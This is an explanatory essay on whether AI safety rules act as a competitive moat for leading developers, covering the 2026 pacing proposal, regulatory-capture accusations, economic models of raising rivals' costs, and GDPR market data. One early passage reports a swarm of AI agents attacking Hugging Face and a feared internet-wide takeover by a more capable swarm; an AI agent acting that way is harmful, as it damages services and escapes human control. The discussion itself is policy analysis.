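# AI safety as a competitive moat: whether safeguards keep rival developers out

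## What it means to call safety a competitive moat

Several of the largest AI companies spend heavily on making their models less dangerous and ask governments to require the same of others. Critics suspect they do this partly to hold back competitors. Safety would then be a "moat", business slang for a lasting protection against competitors. The companies reply that the dangers are real and that the rules they favour burden them most. The dispute covers every kind of safeguard: testing, security, usage limits, disclosure and delay.

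In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked his own industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation. He also pointed to an attack in July by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that act by themselves over many steps, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly might take over the whole internet. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached) with the same access as an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once and called on governments to require it of the other developers. Under his proposal, companies in democracies would then agree to limit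 the pace of progress, for which he sought a narrow waiver from antitrust law, and governments would try to bring authoritarian states into the agreement. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar" and by then a chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, answered on 13 September. His post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints, told Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that their two companies had a duopoly on the most capable models and so didn't need anyone's permission. He told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to give way "so you can form a cartel", or that their favoured evaluators needed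 to police competitors who had not yet reached the frontier. If they held out for their preferred rules, he would take it as another bid for regulatory capture.

Sacks is right that a company that thinks its next model is too dangerous can train it later, but a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei acknowledged this when he said coordination would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic can read that phrase as a confession, while a sympathiser can read it as a plain description of why nobody wants to go first. Events since have not settled which reading is better. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account from Freedom Bunker, reports that in November Anthropic, on its own, postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei at the same time asked Congress for a legal speed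 limit on AI that builds its successors.

### The vocabulary

US officials quickly took up the language of moats. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that he spoke of companies "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". He was giving his personal opinion and named no company. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* records that he also said regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

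In this dispute, an incumbent is a developer established at the frontier, and a challenger is one trying to reach the frontier or undercut the developers there. Many challengers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so customers don't have to buy access from the developer.

In ordinary use, a "barrier to entry" is a cost or condition that keeps a new firm out of a market in which it could otherwise compete. Economists have argued for decades over which costs count. Joe Bain, who made the term famous in the 1950s, defined a barrier broadly as whatever allows established firms to keep their prices above cost over the long run without drawing in new competitors. George Stigler responded in the 1960s with a much narrower definition, under which a barrier is a cost that a newcomer must bear but established firms do not.

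A rule that costs every developer the same amount can be a barrier to entry under Bain's definition but not under Stigler's. A law might, for example, require every developer to spend $50 million a year on outside testing. An incumbent with $20 billion in sales would spend 0.25% of its revenue on this. A challenger that expects $100 million in sales and $60 million in other costs would make $40 million a year without the law but lose $10 million with it, so it would stay out. Stigler would find no barrier, because the incumbent pays the same $50 million. Bain would find one, because the incumbent can keep its prices where they are without a new rival undercutting them. If the law exempted models already on sale, both would call it a barrier. So a company that says it pays too and a critic who says the rule keeps others out may both be right. Critics of the AI companies nearly always mean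 something like Bain's definition.

Regulatory capture is a separate idea, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which it says approved no new trunk airline for 40 years. Capture can happen without bribes or lies, because a regulator who hears mostly from the largest firms and relies on their engineers to explain the technology may come to see the public interest roughly as those firms do.

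### Three questions in one word

Calling a safeguard a moat conflates whether it weakens competition, whether the company wants it for that reason, and whether it is worth having anyway. Evidence on one of these questions is weaker evidence on the others than people tend to assume.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), an Italian newspaper's attack on Amodei, makes claims about effect, motive and justification within a few paragraphs. On effect, it argues that a duty to host evaluators would raise rivals' costs and give Anthropic an advantage, because Anthropic already bears that burden. On motive, it says Anthropic has a public relations problem and a dominant position to maintain. On justification, it objects that Amodei never explains how he got from one incident on a test range to a forecast of an internet-wide takeover, a criticism that would be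 just as strong if Anthropic had no commercial interest in the outcome.

Even if the $50 million testing law does keep the challenger out, the company that lobbied for it may have done so because its own test results frightened it. If a leaked memo showed the company's executives celebrating the challenger's exit, that would settle the motive, but the law might still be worth having if the challenger's model would have helped people make a biological weapon. And if the testing turned out to catch nothing, that would not show that the company had been insincere or that any rival had suffered, since useless tests can be inexpensive.

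People who agree about the companies' motive can still disagree about the remedy, so the motive alone does not settle what the government should do. Sacks thinks the companies are serving themselves and concludes that Washington should not give them the rules they want. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, thinks much the same about their interests but wants the state to do more. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, then observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay his company's stock market listing. He also argues that embedded evaluators would lack what makes bank supervision work if they had no government penalties behind them.

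Whether a developer profits from being believed still matters somewhat, because outsiders cannot check some of its claims. Much of the evidence about what unreleased models can do is held inside the companies, and Sacks himself conceded that he does not see what the developers see in the lab. The profit motive is a reason to want independent testing, but a poor reason to assume that a claim is false.

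Both sides have interests at stake. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* puts the question "Cui bono?" to Amodei, while allowing that he may have some benevolent intentions. Incumbents might profit from rules, but investors in new companies also profit from their absence. Anthropic's own account links safety with commercial success. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's responsible practices attract talented staff and push other companies to copy them. He grants that the strategy works better for whoever is in the lead, but also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. On this account, the good motive and the commercial one mostly favor the same actions, so it is very hard for an outsider to tell which one is behind them.

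### How the accusation grew

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. In a memo leaked earlier that month, "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", a Google engineer had warned that free open models were catching up. Together, the two events made it easy to accuse OpenAI of seeking regulation to keep rivals out. OpenAI said at the time that smaller projects should stay outside any licensing scheme. This did not persuade Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who by October was publicly accusing Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Meta also had a stake in the dispute, because it was giving its Llama models away.

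US Vice President JD Vance took up the charge at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should ask whether it benefits the people or the incumbent. Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, pursued the same question by comparing each large company's stance on AI safety with its finances. In Harrison's account, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold computing power to closed developers and favored closed models, while Meta wanted better AI inside its own products and favored open ones. The method is reasonable, but it applies equally to Harrison, a general partner at a venture firm that backs young companies.

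A few months later, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) made a quite different charge from the left. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, they worried that industry would write a weak federal standard, with little beyond some disclosure duties, and use it to override stricter state laws. Their precedent was a facial recognition law in Washington state that passed with Microsoft's support and called for optional audits where campaigners had wanted a ban on police use. They also noted that AI companies had spent 2023 calling themselves "pro-regulation", and that OpenAI had since proposed making any federal requirements voluntary. That reversal is awkward for the moat theory in its simplest form, because if OpenAI had wanted rules in order to keep rivals out, it should have wanted them more as cheap Chinese models arrived. The change of administration in Washington may explain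 the reversal well enough. A captured regulator can impose heavy rules that shut out challengers or light ones that shield the whole industry from something stricter, and evidence for one kind of capture is not evidence for the other.

By then Sacks had begun his own campaign. In May 2025 he said on the *All-In* podcast that worries about job losses and uncontrolled AI were legitimate, but that Anthropic was exaggerating them to serve an agenda. The quotations come from an admiring profile, Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay on technological optimism and appropriate fear. Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups.

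MEXC's Indonesian-language report *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks* summarises Amodei's published reply. He wrote that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of startups, so harming them would make no sense, and that it had long preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws. The point about startups is weaker than it looks, because those startups are customers and the charge concerns competitors. A company could do very well by keeping rival model developers out while its customers flourished, at least until it raised their prices.

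By 2026 the critics no longer shared much besides the accusation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei called in June for mandatory testing of advanced models. In July Sacks said that branding Chinese open-weight models as tainted by stolen intellectual property would wreck America's open-source sector, because American companies build on them. His examples in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) were the startups Thinking Machines and Cursor, which had both started from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

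The September essay drew objections from many sides. In the left-leaning *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a "ruse". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought President Trump foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply it either. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, saw another attempt by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, an investor in Anthropic, warned of an "oligopoly" with control over policy, and said in the same appearance that he was proud of the investment. His complaint carries a little extra weight because a moat around Anthropic would presumably make him richer, but somewhat less because his firm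 also backs other technology companies.

### The market behind the argument

How much a moat has to protect depends on how competitive the market is, and the critics are inconsistent about this. The Townhall article that reprints Sacks's "duopoly" claim later calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America. Sacks cited market share, revenue growth and model capability to support the duopoly claim but gave no figures.

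Two months later, the word already looked doubtful as a description of capability. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and says that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. This is Google's own claim about one kind of task, but it is hard to reconcile with a frontier that belongs to two firms. Freedom Bunker paraphrases Amodei as saying that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

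By one estimate, open-weight models trail by less than that. A September 2026 report by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months and found that it had narrowed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Mozilla has long championed open software and Amodei sells a closed product, so neither estimate is surprising given its source. The two estimates measure slightly different things, since Chinese models and open-weight models overlap only partly. Townhall also uses a figure of about four months, and predicts that the gap will close on its own unless Washington keeps it open. Sacks said the leading companies claim that their lead is widening.

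Prices for a given level of AI ability have collapsed. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 tracked the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. The price of a million tokens, the fragments of text by which developers charge, fell from $20 in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. This shows how quickly a developer loses pricing power over anything that others can copy, though not that the newest models have become cheap. The figures are now two years old, but Chinese open-weight models were still undercutting American ones in 2026.

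The companies' finances are consistent with this. A Townhall opinion piece that gives no sources for its numbers puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at $10 billion to $15 billion and OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 at about $14 billion. Anthropic has since had two profitable quarters, according to Karpf. Bain would hardly have expected losses this large behind a high barrier to entry, though they don't prove that a company lacks market power, because it may be spending current income on future models.

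Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that the companies "don't have huge moats". He believes many of their safety views are sincere but still warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, thinks the companies have both safety concerns and commercial anxiety, and finds the timing of the call for pacing suspicious. The market figures support her point about commercial anxiety, and they suggest that whatever safeguards the leading companies had adopted or won by late 2026 had done little to keep challengers away.

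Small delays matter when leads are this short. Six weeks, the length of Anthropic's postponement, is about a third of a four-month lead. A leading company loses that third if it waits alone, but keeps its full lead if every other developer has to wait too.

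## When a safety cost helps the firm that pays it

A rule that costs a company money can still increase its profit if the rule also drives competitors out or makes them sell less, because the company can then charge more. Economists worked out when this happens long before anyone applied the idea to AI, and it happens in fewer cases than the word "moat" suggests.

### A fixed cost that keeps a challenger out

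Suppose one incumbent sells access to an AI model and a challenger is deciding whether to build a rival model. The price is P = a − Q, where Q is the total quantity sold and a is the price at which nobody would buy. Each unit costs c to supply, and a − c is $12. Quantities are in billions of units and profits are in billions of dollars, both totaled over the life of one generation of models.

An incumbent with the market to itself makes a margin of 12 − Q on each unit when it sells Q units. Its profit is highest when it sells 6, which earns it 6 × 6 = 36. If the challenger enters, we assume that each firm chooses how much to sell while taking the other's quantity as given. This model, called Cournot competition, suits AI reasonably well because developers have to arrange much of their computing capacity in advance. A firm's most profitable response to a rival that sells q units is to sell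 (12 − q)/2, so each firm sells 4. The margin falls to 4 and each firm earns 16.

Entry costs the challenger 10 for training, staff and so on, which leaves it a profit of 6, so it enters. Suppose a law makes every developer spend a fixed amount F on testing, however much it sells. The challenger's profit would fall to 6 − F, so it stays out if F is above 6. The incumbent then earns 36 − F. Without the law, it would have faced a competitor and earned 16, so the law raises its profit if F is between 6 and 20 billion.

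| Testing law | Does the challenger enter? | Incumbent's profit | Challenger's profit after entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 16 | 6 |
| Both firms pay 2 | Yes | 14 | 4 |
| Both firms pay 7 | No | 29 | 0 |
| Both firms pay 25 | No | 11 | 0 |
| Only the incumbent pays 7 | Yes | 9 | 6 |

An incumbent that backs the $2 billion law out of greed has miscalculated, because the challenger enters anyway. Exemptions, such as those in AI laws that cover only the largest developers, can turn the incumbent's gain into a loss. In the last row, the law exempts the challenger, and the incumbent loses 7 instead of gaining 13. But an exemption for hobbyists and university labs costs the incumbent nothing, because they were never going to compete at the frontier, so a company's support for one is weak evidence of good motives.

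The incumbent gains even more if it already does the testing. An incumbent that voluntarily spends 7 on testing earns 9 against a challenger that doesn't test. If a law makes the challenger pay for testing too, and so keeps it out, the incumbent earns 29, a gain of 20. Il Foglio had this situation in mind when it complained that Anthropic already carries the burden it wants to place on others, but the same applies to any company that did such testing before the law required it.

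With the challenger gone, the price rises by $2 a unit. Customers lose $14 billion, counting both the extra they pay and the purchases they give up, and the challenger loses the $6 billion it would have made. The incumbent gains $13 billion, so the combined loss is $7 billion. On these numbers, the law is worth having if it prevents more than $7 billion of harm, but we can't tell from the incumbent's profit whether it does.

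These results depend on how the firms compete. If they sold identical models and competed only on price, each would undercut the other until the price reached cost. The challenger could never recover its 10, so it would stay out even without a law, and the incumbent would not need one.

### Why an industry would want rules rather than money

The example takes the law as given. *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by Stigler, the economist who gave barriers to entry their narrow definition, addresses how a company might obtain such a law. Stigler assumed that firms, parties and voters pursue their interests rationally, and he treated regulation as something an industry buys with votes and resources such as campaign contributions. As a rule, he wrote, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The industry can often outbid the public because any one measure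 costs each voter too little to be worth looking into, while the industry stands to gain enough to pay for a campaign.

Stigler then argued that an industry with so much influence would not simply ask for cash, because cash attracts newcomers. He estimated that American limits on oil imports cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, and that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. But the existing refiners would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. Control over entry avoids this problem, and Stigler hypothesized that every industry with enough political power will seek it and that regulators will often slow the growth of new firms as well. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell for decades, even though freight grew enormously and, by the end of that period, firms were filing more than 5,000 applications a year.

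Stigler's example closest to a safety rule is the limit on truck weight. Heavy trucks damage roads, and by the early 1930s every American state had a limit. But Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railroad station and just 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more, and so competed with trains. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks were little threat to railroads over long distances) and where more of the highways had good surfaces. The first two findings fit a contest between interest groups, while the third fits officials trying to protect their roads. The study therefore gives some support to both explanations.

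The rest of his evidence is weaker. Stigler also tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust". He acknowledged that some regulations plainly hurt the industry they govern, but called them exceptional and said that the same theory explained them. Because the theory is meant to explain both outcomes, it is hard to refute. Fifty years after the article appeared, a ProMarket essay put overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Stigler is now associated with the phrase "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used it in the article.

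A more moderate version fits AI better. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule can do good on balance, as drug testing may, and still favor large firms, which can bear its costs more easily.

Stigler did not think that industries got everything they wanted from regulation. Public procedure causes delays, and influential outsiders make their own demands. Legislators also give small firms more influence than they would have in the market. Under the oil import program, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. If Stigler's account applies to AI law, even a captured legislature would probably treat small developers gently.

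### Rivals that stay but pay more

A challenger that has already entered is harder to drive out, because it can't recover the 10 it spent on entry. If a testing law then costs each firm 7, the challenger still earns 9 by staying. The incumbent also earns 9 and gains nothing from the 7 it spends on testing.

Costs that grow with every unit sold work differently. One example is a requirement to screen each request to a model for signs of misuse. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak note that the theory traditionally focused on such costs, and they trace its first formal model to the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman.

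*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares the tactic with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until a smaller one gives up. The large firm loses money faster because it sells more, and it has to hope that it can recover the losses later. Raising a competitor's costs doesn't require these losses. The competitor cuts its output at once, so the large firm can raise its price or take more of the market even if nobody leaves. The tactic can also be hard to reverse, which makes it a more believable threat. Its examples include a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing, and a mining case in which an industry-wide wage agreement burdened small, labor-intensive firms more than large, mechanized ones.

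They assumed a market with one dominant firm, which has lower costs and sets the price, and a fringe of small firms that take that price as given. When the fringe's costs rise, it supplies less, and the dominant firm can sell its existing output for more. The dominant firm is sure to gain if the price rises by more than its average cost does. If a rule adds $2 to the price and $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit, the firm earns $1 more per unit even if it keeps its output the same.

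How much the price rises depends largely on whether customers have alternatives. A cut in the fringe's output raises the price sharply if customers have none, but not at all if they can buy something just as good at the old price. The fringe's market share also matters, since burdening firms that sell very little barely affects the price.

The AI frontier has several large developers, so the earlier duopoly model fits it better than a dominant firm with a fringe. In the duopoly, the price rises by one third of the sum of the two firms' unit cost increases. If a rule adds $1 to the incumbent's unit cost and $3 to its rival's, the price rises by $1.33. The incumbent's margin rises from $4 to $4.33 and its sales from 4 billion units to 4.33 billion, so its profit rises from $16 billion to about $18.8 billion. The rival's profit falls to about $5.4 billion. In general, the incumbent gains only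 when the price rises by more than its own unit cost does, which requires the rival's unit cost to rise by more than twice as much as the incumbent's.

That condition is hard to meet. Larger developers may well comply more cheaply per unit, but a rival's burden has to be more than double the larger firm's before the larger firm comes out ahead. An equal increase of $1 cuts each firm's profit to about 13.4. Salop and Scheffman found that equal increases could raise a whole industry's profits, but only if barriers to entry already exist, customers don't cut back much, and the cost of the last unit rises by more than the average cost. A rule that had this effect would leave the firms' relative positions much as they were and make customers pay more.

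The condition is easier to meet for a firm that already bears the cost voluntarily. If the incumbent screens every request at $1 a unit and its rival doesn't, the incumbent earns about 11.1. A law that makes the rival spend the same $1 raises that to 13.4. The incumbent would earn more if neither firm screened, but it still has a clear commercial reason to want the law. It would therefore lobby for the law whether or not its concern for safety was sincere.

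Salop and Scheffman proposed judging such conduct by whether it profits the dominant firm, injures competitors and leaves consumers worse off. Their measure of total welfare counted customers and producers, which is usually enough for an ordinary product. But when a rule is meant to stop a model from helping someone release a virus, that measure leaves out nearly everyone the rule is supposed to protect.

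### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants a legislature to raise its competitors' costs has to offer a reason other than its own profit. It also helps to have allies who believe that reason.

Bruce Yandle came to this idea after joining the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. As an academic, he had thought that regulators chose expensive methods because they didn't understand economics, and he was ready to teach them. But many of them already knew quite a bit of economics, he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He was more surprised to hear from companies that did not always oppose the costly rules, and sometimes feared that he would succeed in getting rid of them.

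Yandle explained this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. Regulators are content too, because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such coalitions did best when they could address a broad public concern, because the proposed solution could then move money from one group to another while citizens believed it only served the public.

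He assumed that regulators want to avoid mistakes, detect violations easily and stay out of trouble with legislators, so they prefer simple rules that apply to everyone alike. Such rules can keep rivals out even if no firm lobbies for them. If an AI regulator required the same tests of every developer only because one checklist is easier to enforce than ten, the cost would still weigh most on the developer with the least revenue.

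The think tank R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in the story of bootleggers and Baptists. That works well enough, but frontier developers fit the bootlegger's role less well. A bootlegger profits from Sunday closing laws by ignoring them, whereas a frontier developer that lobbies for compulsory testing has to do the testing, so it looks more like a large saloon that can afford an expensive license. The closest thing to a bootlegger might be a developer beyond the law's reach, which keeps selling while the others wait for their test results. Unlike in the original story, one company can also hold both roles. Anthropic presents its safety work as good for the world and, in Amodei's account, good for recruiting.

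The story also doesn't settle whether bars should open on Sundays, because the Baptists could be right about alcohol however much their allies earn from the law.

Yandle assumed that everyone contesting a regulation is well informed and that the regulation is worth at least what its supporters spent to get it. On those assumptions, it should last until something disturbs the balance, such as a new technology, a change in the price of labor or materials, or fresh information about who bears the cost. AT&T's telephone monopoly lost much of its protection after microwave and satellite links made its wires less important. AI developers can hardly be so well informed. A rule that suits how a company builds models this year may hamper it two years later, so lobbying for regulation is risky. Yandle himself called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

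### Whether there is anyone to keep out

A rule can keep out only a challenger that would otherwise have entered. If entry in the first example cost $17 billion instead of $10 billion, the challenger would lose money even without a law. The incumbent would earn $36 billion with no competitor, and a $7 billion testing requirement would only reduce that to $29 billion.

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued that the AI industry has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training a model is expensive but answering each additional question costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains users. Those users also supply data that could improve the model and attract more users. If they are right, the largest developers have little need for safety rules to protect them from rivals.

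The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). Both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. They accept that leading the field is enormously expensive, but argue that developers a few months behind can follow cheaply and that this will probably continue. OpenAI said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training V3, a better model, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib concede that the V3 figure excludes the cost of the research behind it, but reply that others can now copy the results.

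They offer two reasons to expect more of this. Better techniques halve training costs about every eight months, according to an estimate they cite from researchers at Epoch AI. A model's ability also rises slowly with computing power, so doubling its performance takes a vast increase in training. A follower that accepts a slightly weaker model can therefore save most of the expense. They compare this to a railroad industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so the first company to build a line would soon lose its advantage.

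They argue that well-designed training problems matter more than user data from a large customer base, because recent progress has come mainly from reinforcement learning. In this method, a model practices on problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. They also think users' preferences differ enough to support several developers, because someone may like one model for writing code and another for mathematics.

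Their weakest point is the claim that training costs are small relative to the market. They compare the $1 billion that training GPT-5 may have cost with the $13 billion or more that OpenAI expected to take in during 2025. But a single training run is only part of the cost of competing, and comparing it with the whole company's revenue, rather than the model's own, makes it look smaller. They acknowledge that frontier developers were losing money, and attribute this mostly to investment in research and growth. That may be right, but a challenger also has to fund research and growth.

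Still, there is strong evidence that followers keep catching up, so a safety rule has challengers to exclude but may soon stop excluding them. In the first example, suppose that the cost of entry falls by half, from $10 billion to $5 billion. The challenger would now keep $11 billion before paying for tests, so a $7 billion requirement no longer deters it. The incumbent earns $9 billion instead of the $16 billion it would have made with no law. The same rule that had made it $13 billion richer now makes it $7 billion poorer. In practice, the cost of entry would fall more slowly for a challenger trying to match the newest models, because those models keep improving. This kind of moat would therefore hold up better against companies that want to lead than against those content to follow.

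The number of incumbents also matters. Goldstein and Salib count roughly four firms at the frontier. In the example, n identical firms each earn (12/(n + 1))² before fixed costs, or 36 for one firm, 16 for two, 5.76 for four and 4 for five. Keeping out a second firm is worth 20 to a lone incumbent. Keeping out a fifth is worth only 1.76 to each of the other four, so none of them would gain from a rule that cost it more than that. Each would also be tempted to leave the lobbying to the other three. Stigler recognized this problem and admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of it. The simple charge that a leading developer wants rules to keep others out is most persuasive when there is one clear leader.

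### Rivals that the rule does not bind

Cheap Chinese models are among American developers' most obvious competitors, and an American law may not apply to them. A foreign challenger outside the law is in the same position as the exempt challenger in the table. It enters the market, and the incumbent that pays 7 for testing earns 9. A rule that raises only the American developer's unit costs also helps the foreign firm. If it adds $1 a unit, the American firm's profit falls from 16 to 11.1 and the foreign firm's rises to 18.8.

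Writing about occupational licensing, Stigler argued that regulating one part of a market is as impossible as organizing an effective union in one part of it. If junior executives in a single state forced up their salaries, for example, employers would recruit elsewhere. In his comparison of American professions, most of the fully licensed ones, such as dentistry and law, served local customers, while professions with a national market, such as engineering and college teaching, had partial licensing or none.

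So an incumbent that wanted to use safety rules as a moat would also need a way to keep unregulated models out of its home market. Import quotas served this purpose for the oil companies. A government could ban the sale or use of foreign models that hadn't passed the same tests, although the ban would be hard to enforce against open-weight models that people had already downloaded. If a company supports domestic testing but doesn't ask for such a ban, its support is poor evidence of a plan to shut out Chinese competitors. Suspicion is more reasonable if the company asks for both, though it might want the ban because a dangerous model does the same damage wherever its developer is based.

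### Rules that make customers more willing to buy

A company can also favor a costly rule for commercial reasons other than keeping rivals out. A hospital that cannot tell a reliable model from an unsafe one may buy neither, and one developer's accident may scare away other developers' customers. A testing requirement that buyers trust could therefore raise demand for the whole industry. A single developer might not achieve this by testing its own models, because buyers would have to take its word for the results.

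Suppose the rule costs each firm 2 and greater trust raises a − c from 12 to 13.5. Each firm then sells 4.5 units at a margin of $4.50, earning 20.25 before the cost of testing. The incumbent ends up with 18.25 instead of 16, and the challenger, after its entry cost, with 8.25 instead of 6. Both firms therefore have a selfish reason to support the rule. The incumbent would break even if a − c rose to only about 12.7, an increase of about 6%.

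Higher demand can undo a moat, because it makes the market more attractive to enter. At a testing cost of 7 the challenger stayed out. If the tests raise a − c from 12 to just 12.5, the challenger can cover all its costs again, and enters. The incumbent is left with about 10.4, less than it would have made with no rule. A small change has this effect because 7 was only just enough to keep the challenger out. But reassuring customers also makes entry more attractive to competitors, so a company that expects a rule to both raise demand and deter entry may be disappointed.

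Salop and Scheffman also recognized that if a measure raises demand, customers may be better off even at a higher price, so one has to weigh the gain against the cost. The benefit to customers depends on the tests being informative, but a certificate that reassures buyers without finding any dangers would raise the developers' profits just as effectively.

### Whether AI rules are unusually easy to capture

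Profiting from a safety rule is different from getting it written. In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, an Open Forum essay in the journal *AI & Society*, Metcalf (2025) argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the technology is complicated, the stakes are high and a few large companies hold most of the power. The essay also describes how captured rules could harm small developers and the public, and finds existing proposals for preventing capture inadequate.

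Concentration is the strongest of Metcalf's reasons. Stigler also thought it plausible that a more concentrated industry could put more resources into campaigning for legislation, because fewer firms can leave the work to others. Complexity also helps the industry, because it makes officials depend on the developers' own engineers.

High stakes could help or hurt a company that wants strict rules. They give it a respectable argument, as the Baptists gave the bootleggers. But Stigler's mechanism depends on voters who don't find an issue worth following, and people follow an issue more closely when they think it might kill them. Metcalf cites surveys in which between 62% and 79% of respondents supported regulating AI. Support that broad makes it easier to pass some law, but it doesn't mean the public will read the clauses that decide who has to comply, which are the ones a company would most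 want to write.

Regulatory capture would not necessarily produce strict rules, either. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps large AI companies' influence over regulation and the narrative about AI, and warns that this influence threatens the rule of law. A company that used such influence to weaken safeguards would not be relying on strict rules to hold back its competitors.

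Metcalf defines capture as powerful organizations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. This definition is also difficult to apply, because whether the enrichment is unjust depends largely on whether the rule was worth having. A testing law that prevented a catastrophe and also made Anthropic richer would be hard to classify. The conditions that Metcalf lists do not help, because a dangerous and complicated technology controlled by a few companies would meet them whether or not its rules were captured.

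## What safety and privacy rules did to competition in other industries

The worked examples show how a costly rule can help an incumbent, but anyone can choose numbers that produce that result. Among real cases from other industries, the best measured are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, and the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act.

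### Websites that dropped their smaller suppliers

The GDPR limits what companies may do with the personal data of people in the EU, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue for breaking it. Websites had reason to worry because most of them rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and many of these vendors track people from site to site.

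Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which vendors the sites kept. They started with the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the US, Canada and worldwide. They opened each home page through a connection that appeared to come from France and logged every outside company the page contacted. They scanned 27,303 sites up to 14 times between 23 May, two days before the law took effect, and early December.

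A week after the deadline, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down about 15% from 14.5, and sites tended to keep the biggest ones. The researchers measured market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero when many tiny firms share a market.

| Vendor market | Just before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
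|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Web hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

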